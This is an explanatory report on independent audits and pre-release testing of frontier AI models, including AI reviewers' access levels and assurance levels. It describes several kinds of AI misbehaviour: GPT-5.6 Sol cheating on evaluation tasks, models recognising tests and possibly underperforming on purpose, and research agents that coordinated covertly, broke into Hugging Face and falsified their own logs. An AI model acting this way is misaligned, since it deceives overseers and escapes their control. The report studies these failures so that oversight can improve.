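The table below compares six releases from 2026. The entries for GPT-6 Astra come from the contents list of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) mentions the AISI section in the Mythos 5.2 card.

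| Model | Tester | Test period | Access | Version | Published |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | METR | Unknown | API, raw chain of thought, set-up guide, questionnaire answers | Final checkpoint, with and without safeguards | METR's report, 26 June |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | METR | 10 business days | API with visible reasoning, 212 benchmark scores, questionnaire, interview | Unknown | Summary in system card and by METR, 1 September |
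| GPT-6 Astra | AISI, Apollo Research | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Sections in system card, 3 September |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | METR | 10 business days | API; anything further unknown | Unknown | Summary in system card and by METR, 22 September |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | METR | Unknown | API, questionnaire, interview | Early snapshot | Summary in system card and by METR, 9 November |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | AISI | Unknown | Unknown | Pre-release version | Section in system card, November; AISI's report, 2 December |
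| GPT-6.2 Astra | SecureBio | 18 days from first access to final report | Versions with and without safeguards | Pre-release version, then updated launch candidates | SecureBio's summary and technical report, 2 December |

METR's ten business days are half the period that Charnock and colleagues take from the EU's code of practice.

### What a short test period prevents

A tester who has ten days has to use tests prepared beforehand. AI Lab Watch estimated that a good set of evaluations takes around 10,000 hours of work. Finishing that in ten business days would take 125 people working eight hours a day.

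Outside testers have a problem when a model outgrows the existing tests. In June 2026, METR gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks, chosen to get a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tested had failed. METR (2026) could not establish an upper limit, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks to do so with tests alone. It still thought the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, partly because the results fitted the general trend and partly because of a small amount of information from Anthropic. That may well be right, but these reasons are weaker evidence than a test the model fails.

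A short testing period also makes it harder to find out everything a model can do. A model's score depends on the instructions it gets, the tools it can use and the software that connects them, and testers need several attempts to find a combination that works well. Developers can speed this up by providing guidance. For example, OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding software, for GPT-5.6 Sol. If testers still run out of time, they may mistake a problem with their own set-up for a limit of the model.

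The results for GPT-5.6 Sol show how much can depend on following up a surprise. METR wanted to measure the model's time horizon, which is the length of task (in hours of work for a skilled person) that it completes half the time. But the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic software, for example by extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR calculated the result in three ways:

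| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR regards none of these as a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that interval is so wide. METR also suspects that the wording of the tasks affects how often models cheat. Testers could investigate by closing the loopholes, rewording the instructions and running everything again. METR does not blame a lack of time, but a fixed launch date tends to leave too little time for this kind of work. METR instead based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others on the general trend and on benchmark scores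 from OpenAI.

Measuring rare behaviour also takes many repetitions. In 2026, AISI tested whether Claude models would continue research sabotage that was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.6 did so 3% of the time. With 100 attempts per model, that would be seven cases against three, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The same difference in rates would be very unlikely to arise by chance with 1,000 attempts each, but if each attempt takes a model many hours, that many may not fit into two weeks.

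### When a model suspects a test

More time would not solve the problem of evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. The forum writer cheema (2026) notes in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a model may mention this recognition in its answer or reasoning, or show it only in its internal activity.

In a behavioural test, the tester observes a model in hundreds of invented situations and infers how it will act in millions of real ones. This only works if the model behaves similarly in both, and a model that can tell them apart might not. Apollo Research (2026) describes an especially bad case, in which a model that can both deceive people and recognise tests appears harmless until its release. Apollo also expects more capable models to be better at hiding their awareness of being tested. A test could also make a model look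 more harmful than it is, if the model breaks a rule because it assumes that nobody real will suffer.

This is less of a problem for tests of ability. A model that solves a hard problem during a test is able to solve it, whatever it believes about the situation. A low score is less conclusive, because the model may have deliberately underperformed.

Awareness of being tested has become very common in at least one leading model. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The model may not have been sure, and the figure does not show that the suspicion changed what it did. Testers could check by comparing its behaviour when it suspects a test with its behaviour when it doesn't, but this is hard because only 4% of the cases remain for the second group.

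Anthropic's own, narrower figure for the same model is 43%. Investigators looked at the model's internal activity in simulated situations and counted a case only if awareness of a test seemed to shape a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema fairly complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in what direction. If awareness made the model slightly more polite in those cases, the test results would still be useful, but if it stopped the model from deceiving people, the results would be badly misleading.

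Models also seem to behave differently depending on who is asking. In August 2026, the non-profit laboratory Transluce reported that models' behaviour changed when it varied who the user appeared to be but kept the task the same. The effects were small on average, but models tended to be more cautious with people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models' reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that newer models' reasoning no longer shows this.

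The Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being observed. Steinhardt objects that random samples of real use don't let anyone anticipate new problems. Both have a point, and an auditor could both sample real use and run tests designed to find new problems, but only the tests can take place before the model has users.

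Testers could rely less on staged situations if they could trust what a model writes while it reasons, but that is becoming harder too. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) used results from AISI's pre-release tests to study how easily a monitor can catch a model doing something undesirable. They found that many of the properties that make such monitoring possible are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

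GPT-5.6 Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI's monitoring of internal use caught relevant incidents, which OpenAI shared with METR. METR found this reassuring because it suggests that OpenAI would also notice something worse. A future model with a much cleaner record could worry METR more, since it might have learned to avoid detection. METR says an evaluator would need deep access to the developer's internal systems to tell whether such a model behaves well or is hiding misbehaviour, and traditional testing before release does not provide that access.

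## Reviews of internal use, risk reports and company practice

Pre-release tests can only cover models that the developer intends to release. They would not have covered the model behind most of the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 95% of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI says it did not intend for production.

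Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions. They use the term "abstraction error" for a wrong conclusion an auditor reaches by treating one part of a company, or a simplified picture of it, as enough to judge the rest.

### Four ways to mistake a part for the whole

Brundage and colleagues name four such errors. One is to examine only the best-behaved version of a system. The version with all its filters is the easiest to give an outsider, and it usually produces the most reassuring results. If SecureBio had tested GPT-6.2 Astra only with full safeguards, it would not have learned that the underlying model would comply with requests for help evading DNA screening.

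Another is to overlook a change in configuration, meaning the system's tools, permissions, standing instructions or settings. For example, an auditor might test a coding agent without internet access, and the firm might connect it to the internet a week later. The audit report would then accurately describe a configuration that is no longer in use.

Parts of a system that are safe separately can be unsafe in combination. OpenAI ran its test agents in separate sandboxes and let them install software from an internal package store called Artifactory. But Artifactory did not keep its users' activity apart, so the agents could leave messages for one another in its cache. An auditor who examined one agent in one sandbox would have had little chance of noticing this.

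Finally, a firm may protect its model weights poorly even if its product is secure. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its filters, however hard those are for customers to get past. Testing through an API doesn't show how hard the weights would be to steal, so someone has to examine the firm's computers and find out who can access the files.

### Checking a developer's argument

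Reviewers can look beyond a single product by examining a risk report, a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose. They check whether the evidence supports the conclusion and whether the developer has left out anything important.

In a 2025 pilot report on sabotage, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a "very low" but not negligible risk of acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The argument covered both internal and customer use, and extended to future models within a stated scope. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, along with other material, so METR could see what the public version left out.

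METR published its review on 28 October 2025, five months after the release of Opus 4 and too late to affect it. METR thought the process came much closer than earlier work to the rigorous scrutiny it hopes for, but warned that its practices would not work if a developer tried to game the review. A reviewer who works from documents the firm selects may not notice if one is missing.

METR has since reviewed several more of Anthropic's reports. In March 2026, METR (2026) examined the unredacted sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and found that it generally presented the evidence clearly. METR next reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That section deals with the danger that AI takes over AI development and speeds it up beyond anyone's control. This review was much more critical, and METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its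 conclusion.

Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how its staff used the models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR had also found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating it fully. Both problems were in Anthropic's reasoning about its evidence, so no benchmark would have revealed them.

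The report also relied on internal test suites and on monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether the company was right to keep it out of the report.

### Checking an experiment that outsiders cannot repeat

In 2025, outside assessors checked an experiment that OpenAI had run on its gpt-oss models. The company had retrained the models to find out whether an attacker could raise their biology or cybersecurity abilities to the level that its safety framework calls "High".

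OpenAI gave the assessors records of the models' attempts at the test tasks and details of the retraining method. Over several weeks, it collected structured recommendations about the method and the tests, and adopted some of them.

OpenAI retrained the models to see what somebody else could turn them into, since testing them only as OpenAI had originally trained them would have been of limited use for that. The assessors did not repeat the retraining. They could point out that OpenAI had neglected a promising method of attack, but they would probably have missed a bug that left no trace in the records. OpenAI's conclusion also depends on whether it tried about as hard as a determined attacker would.

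### How fast Anthropic is improving its models

In September 2026, before Claude Opus 5.5 was released, METR asked whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. METR had ten business days of API access and five test tasks. Such tasks can help answer the first question, but they don't measure how fast work at Anthropic progressed over the preceding year, which is what the second question is about.

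METR was already investigating that history in much more depth. From 12 August to 29 October, it had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic, or roughly 28 person-weeks of work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about 15 interviews and examined data on training, computing power, staffing, and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, as well as forecasts of a future model's performance. METR took no fee but had its usual free access to the models, which it used mostly to analyse data. Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

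METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It added that a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it. The main evidence it could publish was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score:

| Way of calculating | Speed since October 2025, compared with before |
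| --- | --- |
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration. It attributes perhaps 80% of the current speed-up to AI, but calls this a guess.

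Including the unreleased models affected the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at the old pace. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build better AI.) He thinks that argument no longer works when the unreleased models are included.

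METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens by stating that METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and used that right extensively. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

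Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible, because a detailed account of what makes its research faster would be useful to every competitor. But METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts might well have interpreted it differently if they had been able to see it.

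### Two versions of the August risk report

During the same investigation, METR compared the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report with a private one. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the difference. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate of the speedup was just below a factor of 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

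METR calculated that one leading indicator in the private version implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was literally consistent with Anthropic's best estimate, but it understated the acceleration. People who read only the public version could not have known this, or how close the judgment was.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models the company had on 15 July were low, but thinks those models may plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The review appeared on 5 November, 16 weeks after that date. That is a long time to wait for a second opinion on an early warning when Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before.

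### Agents inside four companies

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) presents a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, covering 16 February to 16 March. METR examined whether AI agents used inside these companies might start a "rogue deployment", in which a group of agents keeps running without human knowledge.

The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to information about how staff used them. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the main conclusion was that the agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment. METR said the companies made no redactions important to its conclusions other than those the report noted. However, the findings cover only one month, and OpenAI's research agents made the question of rogue deployments more urgent less than four months later.

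### The Hugging Face investigation

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. Each agent had to break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and retrieve a "flag", a piece of data that proves success. ExploitGym's creators estimate that about 30–40% of the tasks are impossible to solve as intended. Agents given impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered other agents through Artifactory.

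OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation on 29 July. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) calls this the only external investigation of the breach. The paper adds that the breach did not trigger mandatory reporting under California's law, which defines a critical safety incident narrowly.

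The two sides agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what happened in what order, how the agents reasoned, whether they concealed their actions, how they worked together, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the benchmark contributed.

METR used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The investigators spoke with nine researchers in some depth and received the contents of the agents' message board. They also received about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning.

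OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit, and the investigators learned this much only because they returned. For the first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which overlapped with the earlier ones, from a broader search for agents that had used the message board. Until the third visit, the investigators thought "PHASEONE", a word that appeared throughout the messages, referred to a stage in a project, but it was an agent's name.

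The investigators also tested whether the new data was complete. They picked 100 messages at random and tried to find the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the data covered slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the main week. Other auditors could use this simple check whenever a company chooses which records they see.

Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But their reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to read their transcripts and reject any flag obtained illegitimately. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find clues about how the scorer worked. OpenAI had never switched on such a transcript check, so the flags they already had would have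 passed.

The agents also developed ways to falsify records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained such falsifications. All the ones the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but the investigators could not rule out subtler cases. This is an unusual problem for an auditor because a company's logs can be wrong even when it hands them over in good faith.

### What the investigators could not examine

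The investigators could not run the research model, which OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. They could ask OpenAI for more data but could not retrieve it from the company's systems themselves. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training, whether it was part of a broader pattern, whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, and whether its planned fixes were adequate.

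OpenAI could also redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. It limited the published report to 30 verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, compared with over 100 in the private version. METR says that, apart from the omissions it notes, OpenAI redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

The three investigators had six days, far too little time to read over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. They had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the reading. The same model ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. It produced more than a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes, some of which the investigators took a while to catch. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them, but were not confident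 that they would have noticed.

METR acknowledges that it knew its report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of its judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. Auditors who depend on developers for future invitations will always face this pressure, whether or not they are paid.

OpenAI's technical report covers much of what lay outside the investigators' scope. It describes how agents had already used Artifactory to communicate in May, then later compromised it and caused an outage in early July. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and did not check its claims. The public therefore has only OpenAI's explanation of why nobody stopped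 the agents earlier, which is the question most relevant to judging how the company is run.

OpenAI also says that its production guardrails would have detected the incident as unsafe. If so, customers were using a better-guarded system than OpenAI's own researchers were, and an auditor who looked only at the product would have judged the company too favorably.

METR has said that a thorough search for the root cause would require investigators to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, and search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see what changed, as The Decoder reports. METR could do none of this at OpenAI, but it published within four weeks of the agreement. It argues that narrower investigations are useful because they can establish the basic facts sooner.

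### Does the company follow its own rules?

None of these reviews was designed to check systematically whether a developer follows its safety framework. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* proposes that an independent party do so. Suppose a framework requires staff to investigate every escape from a test environment within 48 hours. A reviewer could pick ten escapes from the logs, ask for the record of each investigation, and count how many met the deadline. If the reviewer found an escape that nobody had investigated, as one might have at OpenAI in June 2026, the company could learn about the problem before it led to something worse.

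According to the paper, such reviews would probably reassure company leaders and outsiders, and make companies more likely to keep their commitments. The paper also describes three drawbacks. Giving reviewers access to sensitive documents creates a security risk, the work costs money, and a bad result can damage the company's reputation. The paper suggests that practices from other industries could reduce these problems but not remove them.

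A company would have to decide who carries out the review, what they may see, how they judge compliance, how much they publish, when reviews take place, and what the company does with the findings. For each question, the paper outlines a minimalist, a more ambitious and a comprehensive approach. A company could therefore start small, for example with a yearly review of a few commitments.

A good result would show only that the company had done what it promised. A firm with a weak framework could pass easily, while one with strict rules might fail on a technicality. Publishing the results could also tempt companies to make vaguer promises. Some commitments are hard to judge. METR had extensive access at Anthropic but still said only that the company's models had "plausibly" crossed the early warning threshold, because the speed of research is difficult to measure. Reviewers would need to say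 when a rule is too vague to check, and to criticise the framework as well as the company's compliance with it.

### Where pre-release tests would have fallen short

A test of a finished model would have missed the decisive evidence in each of these cases:

| Case | Decisive evidence | What a test of the released model could show |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's February 2026 risk report | The design of the staff survey and the reasoning built on it | How well a model does research tasks |
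| gpt-oss | Records of OpenAI's attempts to make the models dangerous | How the models behave before anyone retrains them |
| Acceleration at Anthropic | Scores of unreleased models, training data, interviews | What one model can do |
| Anthropic's August 2026 risk report | The private version | Nothing about the difference in wording |
| Hugging Face breach | The message board and the agents' transcripts | How GPT-5.6 Sol behaves, but not the research model |

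Developers need tests of individual models as well as company reviews. METR's eleven-week review at Anthropic would not have shown whether a new model helps people order dangerous DNA. SecureBio took five days to find out whether GPT-6.2 Astra does, and its result led to a change before launch. Most of the company reviews came after the decisions they might have influenced.

GPT-5.6 Sol went through both within two months. Before the model's release, METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught it misbehaving, but could not tell from this whether OpenAI would act on a more serious warning. METR published its report on 26 June 2026. According to OpenAI, one of its models first gained administrator access to Artifactory on the same day.

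## How much access auditors need

The three investigators at OpenAI could read the agents' transcripts, but without access to the research model they could not test whether it would attack again under slightly different instructions. Auditors describe such limits using the software-testing terms black-box, grey-box and white-box access.

### Access to the model

With black-box access, the auditor chooses inputs and sees only the outputs. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares this to judging software without reading or changing its source code. Black-box access can still reveal more than the public product does. Charnock and colleagues count tests with the filters switched off, like SecureBio's, as black-box access because the auditor still cannot see the model's internals.

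Grey-box access adds some of those internals, such as the probability the model assigns to each possible next word. This helps an auditor see how close a model came to doing something it didn't do. Suppose a model starts its reply to a dangerous request with a refusal 9,999 times in 10,000, and with "Certainly" the other time. An auditor who sends the request 100 times has about a 1% chance of seeing "Certainly". With access to the probabilities, the auditor would see the 0.01% chance after a single request, but still wouldn't know whether the rest of the answer would be useful to a criminal.

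White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, its activations (the numbers passing through it as it works) and its gradients, which show how a small change would affect the output. Auditors can use gradients to search for inputs that make the model misbehave but that nobody would think of trying. These inputs often look like gibberish, and Casper and colleagues think that people or black-box searches would be very unlikely to find them. Attackers can get some of this benefit without access to the target model's internals. Several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from white-box searches on openly available models and also worked on the closed ones.

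Access to a model's internals can also provide evidence that a problem is absent. Casper and colleagues give the example of an auditor checking whether a model flatters users by adjusting its answers to their politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only compare answers to users who say they are conservative or liberal, and can never test every question. With access to the internals, the auditor can train a simple classifier to predict the user's politics from the model's activations. If every classifier the auditor tries fails, the model probably doesn't represent the user's politics and so can't adjust its answers to them. This isn't proof, because a better classifier might succeed.

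Researchers define black-box, grey-box and white-box access differently. Casper and colleagues treat retraining the model as white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count retraining on the auditor's own data as grey-box. Brundage and colleagues count seeing the raw scores for each possible next word as black-box access, but Charnock and colleagues don't. An audit report should therefore list what the auditors were able to do.

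### Access to records and people

Auditors cannot settle questions about the company or the model's history by examining the finished model, however much access they have to it. Casper and colleagues use the term "outside-the-box" to mean access to information such as code, training data, documentation and internal test results.

An auditor with access to the training data can check whether a model had already seen the questions in a test. Without the data, an unusually high score is only grounds for suspicion. But Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues point out in *Auditing AI* that nobody can tell from the training data whether a hiring system discriminates, because the same data can produce one system that does and another that doesn't.

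Internal documents can show which results a company left out. The least informative disclosures Charnock and colleagues describe are yes-or-no statements. OpenAI once gave METR such a statement, confirming that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. With the full test reports and transcripts, an auditor could check whether a low score reflects a real limit of the model or too little effort in testing, and whether the company tested the model only with its safeguards on.

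Logs record what a system did when nobody was testing it. Records of computing power can also point to a large training run that the company never mentioned, which an auditor would miss by testing only the models the company listed.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to talk to people in safety, security, policy and product teams, and to compare what they hear with the written policy. A reviewer might mention in an interview, for example, that the evidence arrived ten minutes before the deadline, which a completed release checklist wouldn't show.

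In *Can AI be Auditable?*, Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) describe incomplete documentation and poor logging as common obstacles to AI audits. Developers often work on several projects at once and regard documentation as optional and time-consuming.

### Four levels of assurance

More access usually lets an auditor be more confident, and readers of an audit need to know how confident they can be. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to indicate this. The table gives their view in January 2026, including when they expected each level to become feasible.

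| Level | Duration | Typical access | Can detect | Cannot detect | Readiness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning text and switchable filters; some documents and written statements; key staff | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and documents; basic failures of safeguards | Abilities that need skilled coaxing; gaps between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; deliberate concealment | Achievable, with early pilots done |
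| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access to key systems; samples of logs and training data; computing, incident and decision records; staff from several teams | Negligence; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined; cherry-picked results; basic security failures | Problems outside the sample; long-running concealment; hidden training runs; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
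| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; training data, detailed logs and internal safety messages; authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting; large hidden training runs; important false statements | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring; compromised hardware supply | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs, weights and data; several independent teams; inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways to evade checks; unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

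The dates for the two highest levels were based on the assumption that significant investment would begin soon. For AAL-2, firms would also have to invest in protecting their secrets and standardising audit methods.

At AAL-1, auditors largely rely on what the company tells them. They might conclude that three weeks of testing through an API found no evidence that a system can reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves. They might rerun some of the company's tests and confirm that the company followed its own release rules for a particular launch. Audits at both levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud, which the two higher levels are meant to find. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

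The levels are easy to confuse with the three Access Levels that Charnock and colleagues propose, which describe what an evaluator receives. AL1 is black-box access with minimal information, AL2 is grey-box access with substantial information, and AL3 is white-box access with comprehensive information. An evaluator with excellent access could still do poor work that deserves little confidence.

No published audit appears to have carried the AAL-2 label by December 2026, though there may be private ones. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage mentions plans for pilot audits at AVERI, a think tank that promotes AI auditing. METR's review of how fast Anthropic was improving its models is probably the closest published example. Its length, staff interviews and internal data fit AAL-2 fairly well, but METR was investigating only one question. An AAL-2 auditor would also examine release decisions,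 use the model's internals to look for deliberate underperformance, and confirm that the audited model was the one in use.

### Whether black-box access is enough

Cen and colleagues think that black-box access to the final model is more than enough in many cases. They compare it to crash-testing a car, which shows how the whole car behaves without requiring the tester to inspect every part. The same data, training method or model design can lead to many different systems, whereas a test of the final model examines the system people will use. They would add limited access to the other material where it helps, but they worry that demanding full access would expose trade secrets and discourage innovation. Google made a stronger claim in 2021 while lobbying the European Union over its AI Act, saying there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to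 its source code, such as testing its inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues call this claim unsubstantiated.

The crash test is a good comparison when the auditor knows what to test for. To check whether a hiring system recommends men more often than women, for example, the auditor can submit many applications and count the recommendations. The comparison is weaker for a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger, because the auditor would have to guess the trigger. The access an auditor needs may therefore depend on what the audit is for, an idea Sarah Cen later helped to test in an experiment with Salil Goyal and Daniel Ho.

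### An experiment with artificial auditors

Goyal and colleagues replaced the human auditor with a probe, a small neural network that receives information about a target model and gives a verdict. They trained probes with different amounts of access, data and "compute", and compared the verdicts with the known truth. Access ranged from the target's answer alone to its hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output. Data was the number of queries or transcripts, and compute was the size of the probe. They ran each combination 64 times with different random choices.

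The probes had to estimate a classifier's fairness gap, which is the difference between its average predictions for two groups. For example, if a hiring classifier recommends 60% of men and 45% of women, the gap is 0.15. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data, rewarding some for a large gap and penalising others for one. They trained the probes on 1,155 of these classifiers and used 253 new ones for the final test.

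For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, going from 4 queries to 100 reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. Making the probe larger reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, depending on the number of queries. Access to the hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see the outputs mostly needs more of them.

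**Manipulated responses.** In the next task, a dishonest developer receives one input from the auditor but returns the model's response to another. For example, a lender asked about an applicant the model rejected might return the result for a similar applicant the model accepted. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,500 classifiers for this task. They chose substitute inputs that produced the opposite answer with about the same confidence, to make the swap hard to spot.

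The measure of success was AUROC, the chance that a probe rates a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Probes given only the yes-or-no answer stayed at about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of queries. On average, the raw score behind the answer added 0.08, the last hidden layer 0.06, the middle layer almost nothing, and the first layer 0.05. The first layer is closest to the input, so it may preserve traces of it that later layers lose. More queries helped up to about 100 per model, and larger probes rarely helped.

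The result depends on how carefully the developer cheats. In an easier version of the task, Goyal and colleagues picked the nearest input with the opposite answer. These inputs tended to be borderline cases with raw scores close to zero, so the raw score alone was enough to detect nearly all the swaps.

**Lies.** For the last task, the targets were four openly available language models from Mistral, Google (Gemma), Meta (Llama) and Alibaba (Qwen), with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Goyal and colleagues used existing transcripts in which the model was instructed either to be truthful or to deceive the user. In one, Llama's reply describes Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, as a type of traditional Kyrgyz cuisine. The probe's input included the question and the reply but not the instruction.

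The table gives the average AUROC over the four models for the largest probes.

| What the probe could see | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question and reply | 0.70 | 0.86 |
| Also a summary of word probabilities | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Also one hidden layer, near the output | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| Also five deeper layers | 0.94 | 0.99 |

A single hidden layer provided most of the benefit, and the next five added very little. Probe size hardly mattered either, since making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts.

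The probes did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With all the layers and 3,000 transcripts, they averaged 0.99 on familiar lies and 0.67 on new ones. In one of the new settings, a user with harmful intentions asks a multiple-choice question, and the model lies by picking an answer it doesn't believe. Here the Llama probe scored 0.57 with access to word probabilities but no hidden layers, and 0.49, no better than guessing, with all the layers. When probes had access to hidden layers, training on more transcripts also tended to lower their scores on new lies. Goyal and colleagues suspect that the probes had partly learned to recognise traces of an instruction to lie. A model that lies for its own reasons, which is the kind an auditor would worry about most, might not show those traces.

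### When one resource can replace another

In the lie task, 3,000 transcripts without hidden layers gave a slightly worse result on average than 100 transcripts with one (0.90 against 0.92). But the models differed:

| Model | 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 100 transcripts, one hidden layer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Gemma | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Llama | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Qwen | 0.88 | 0.98 |

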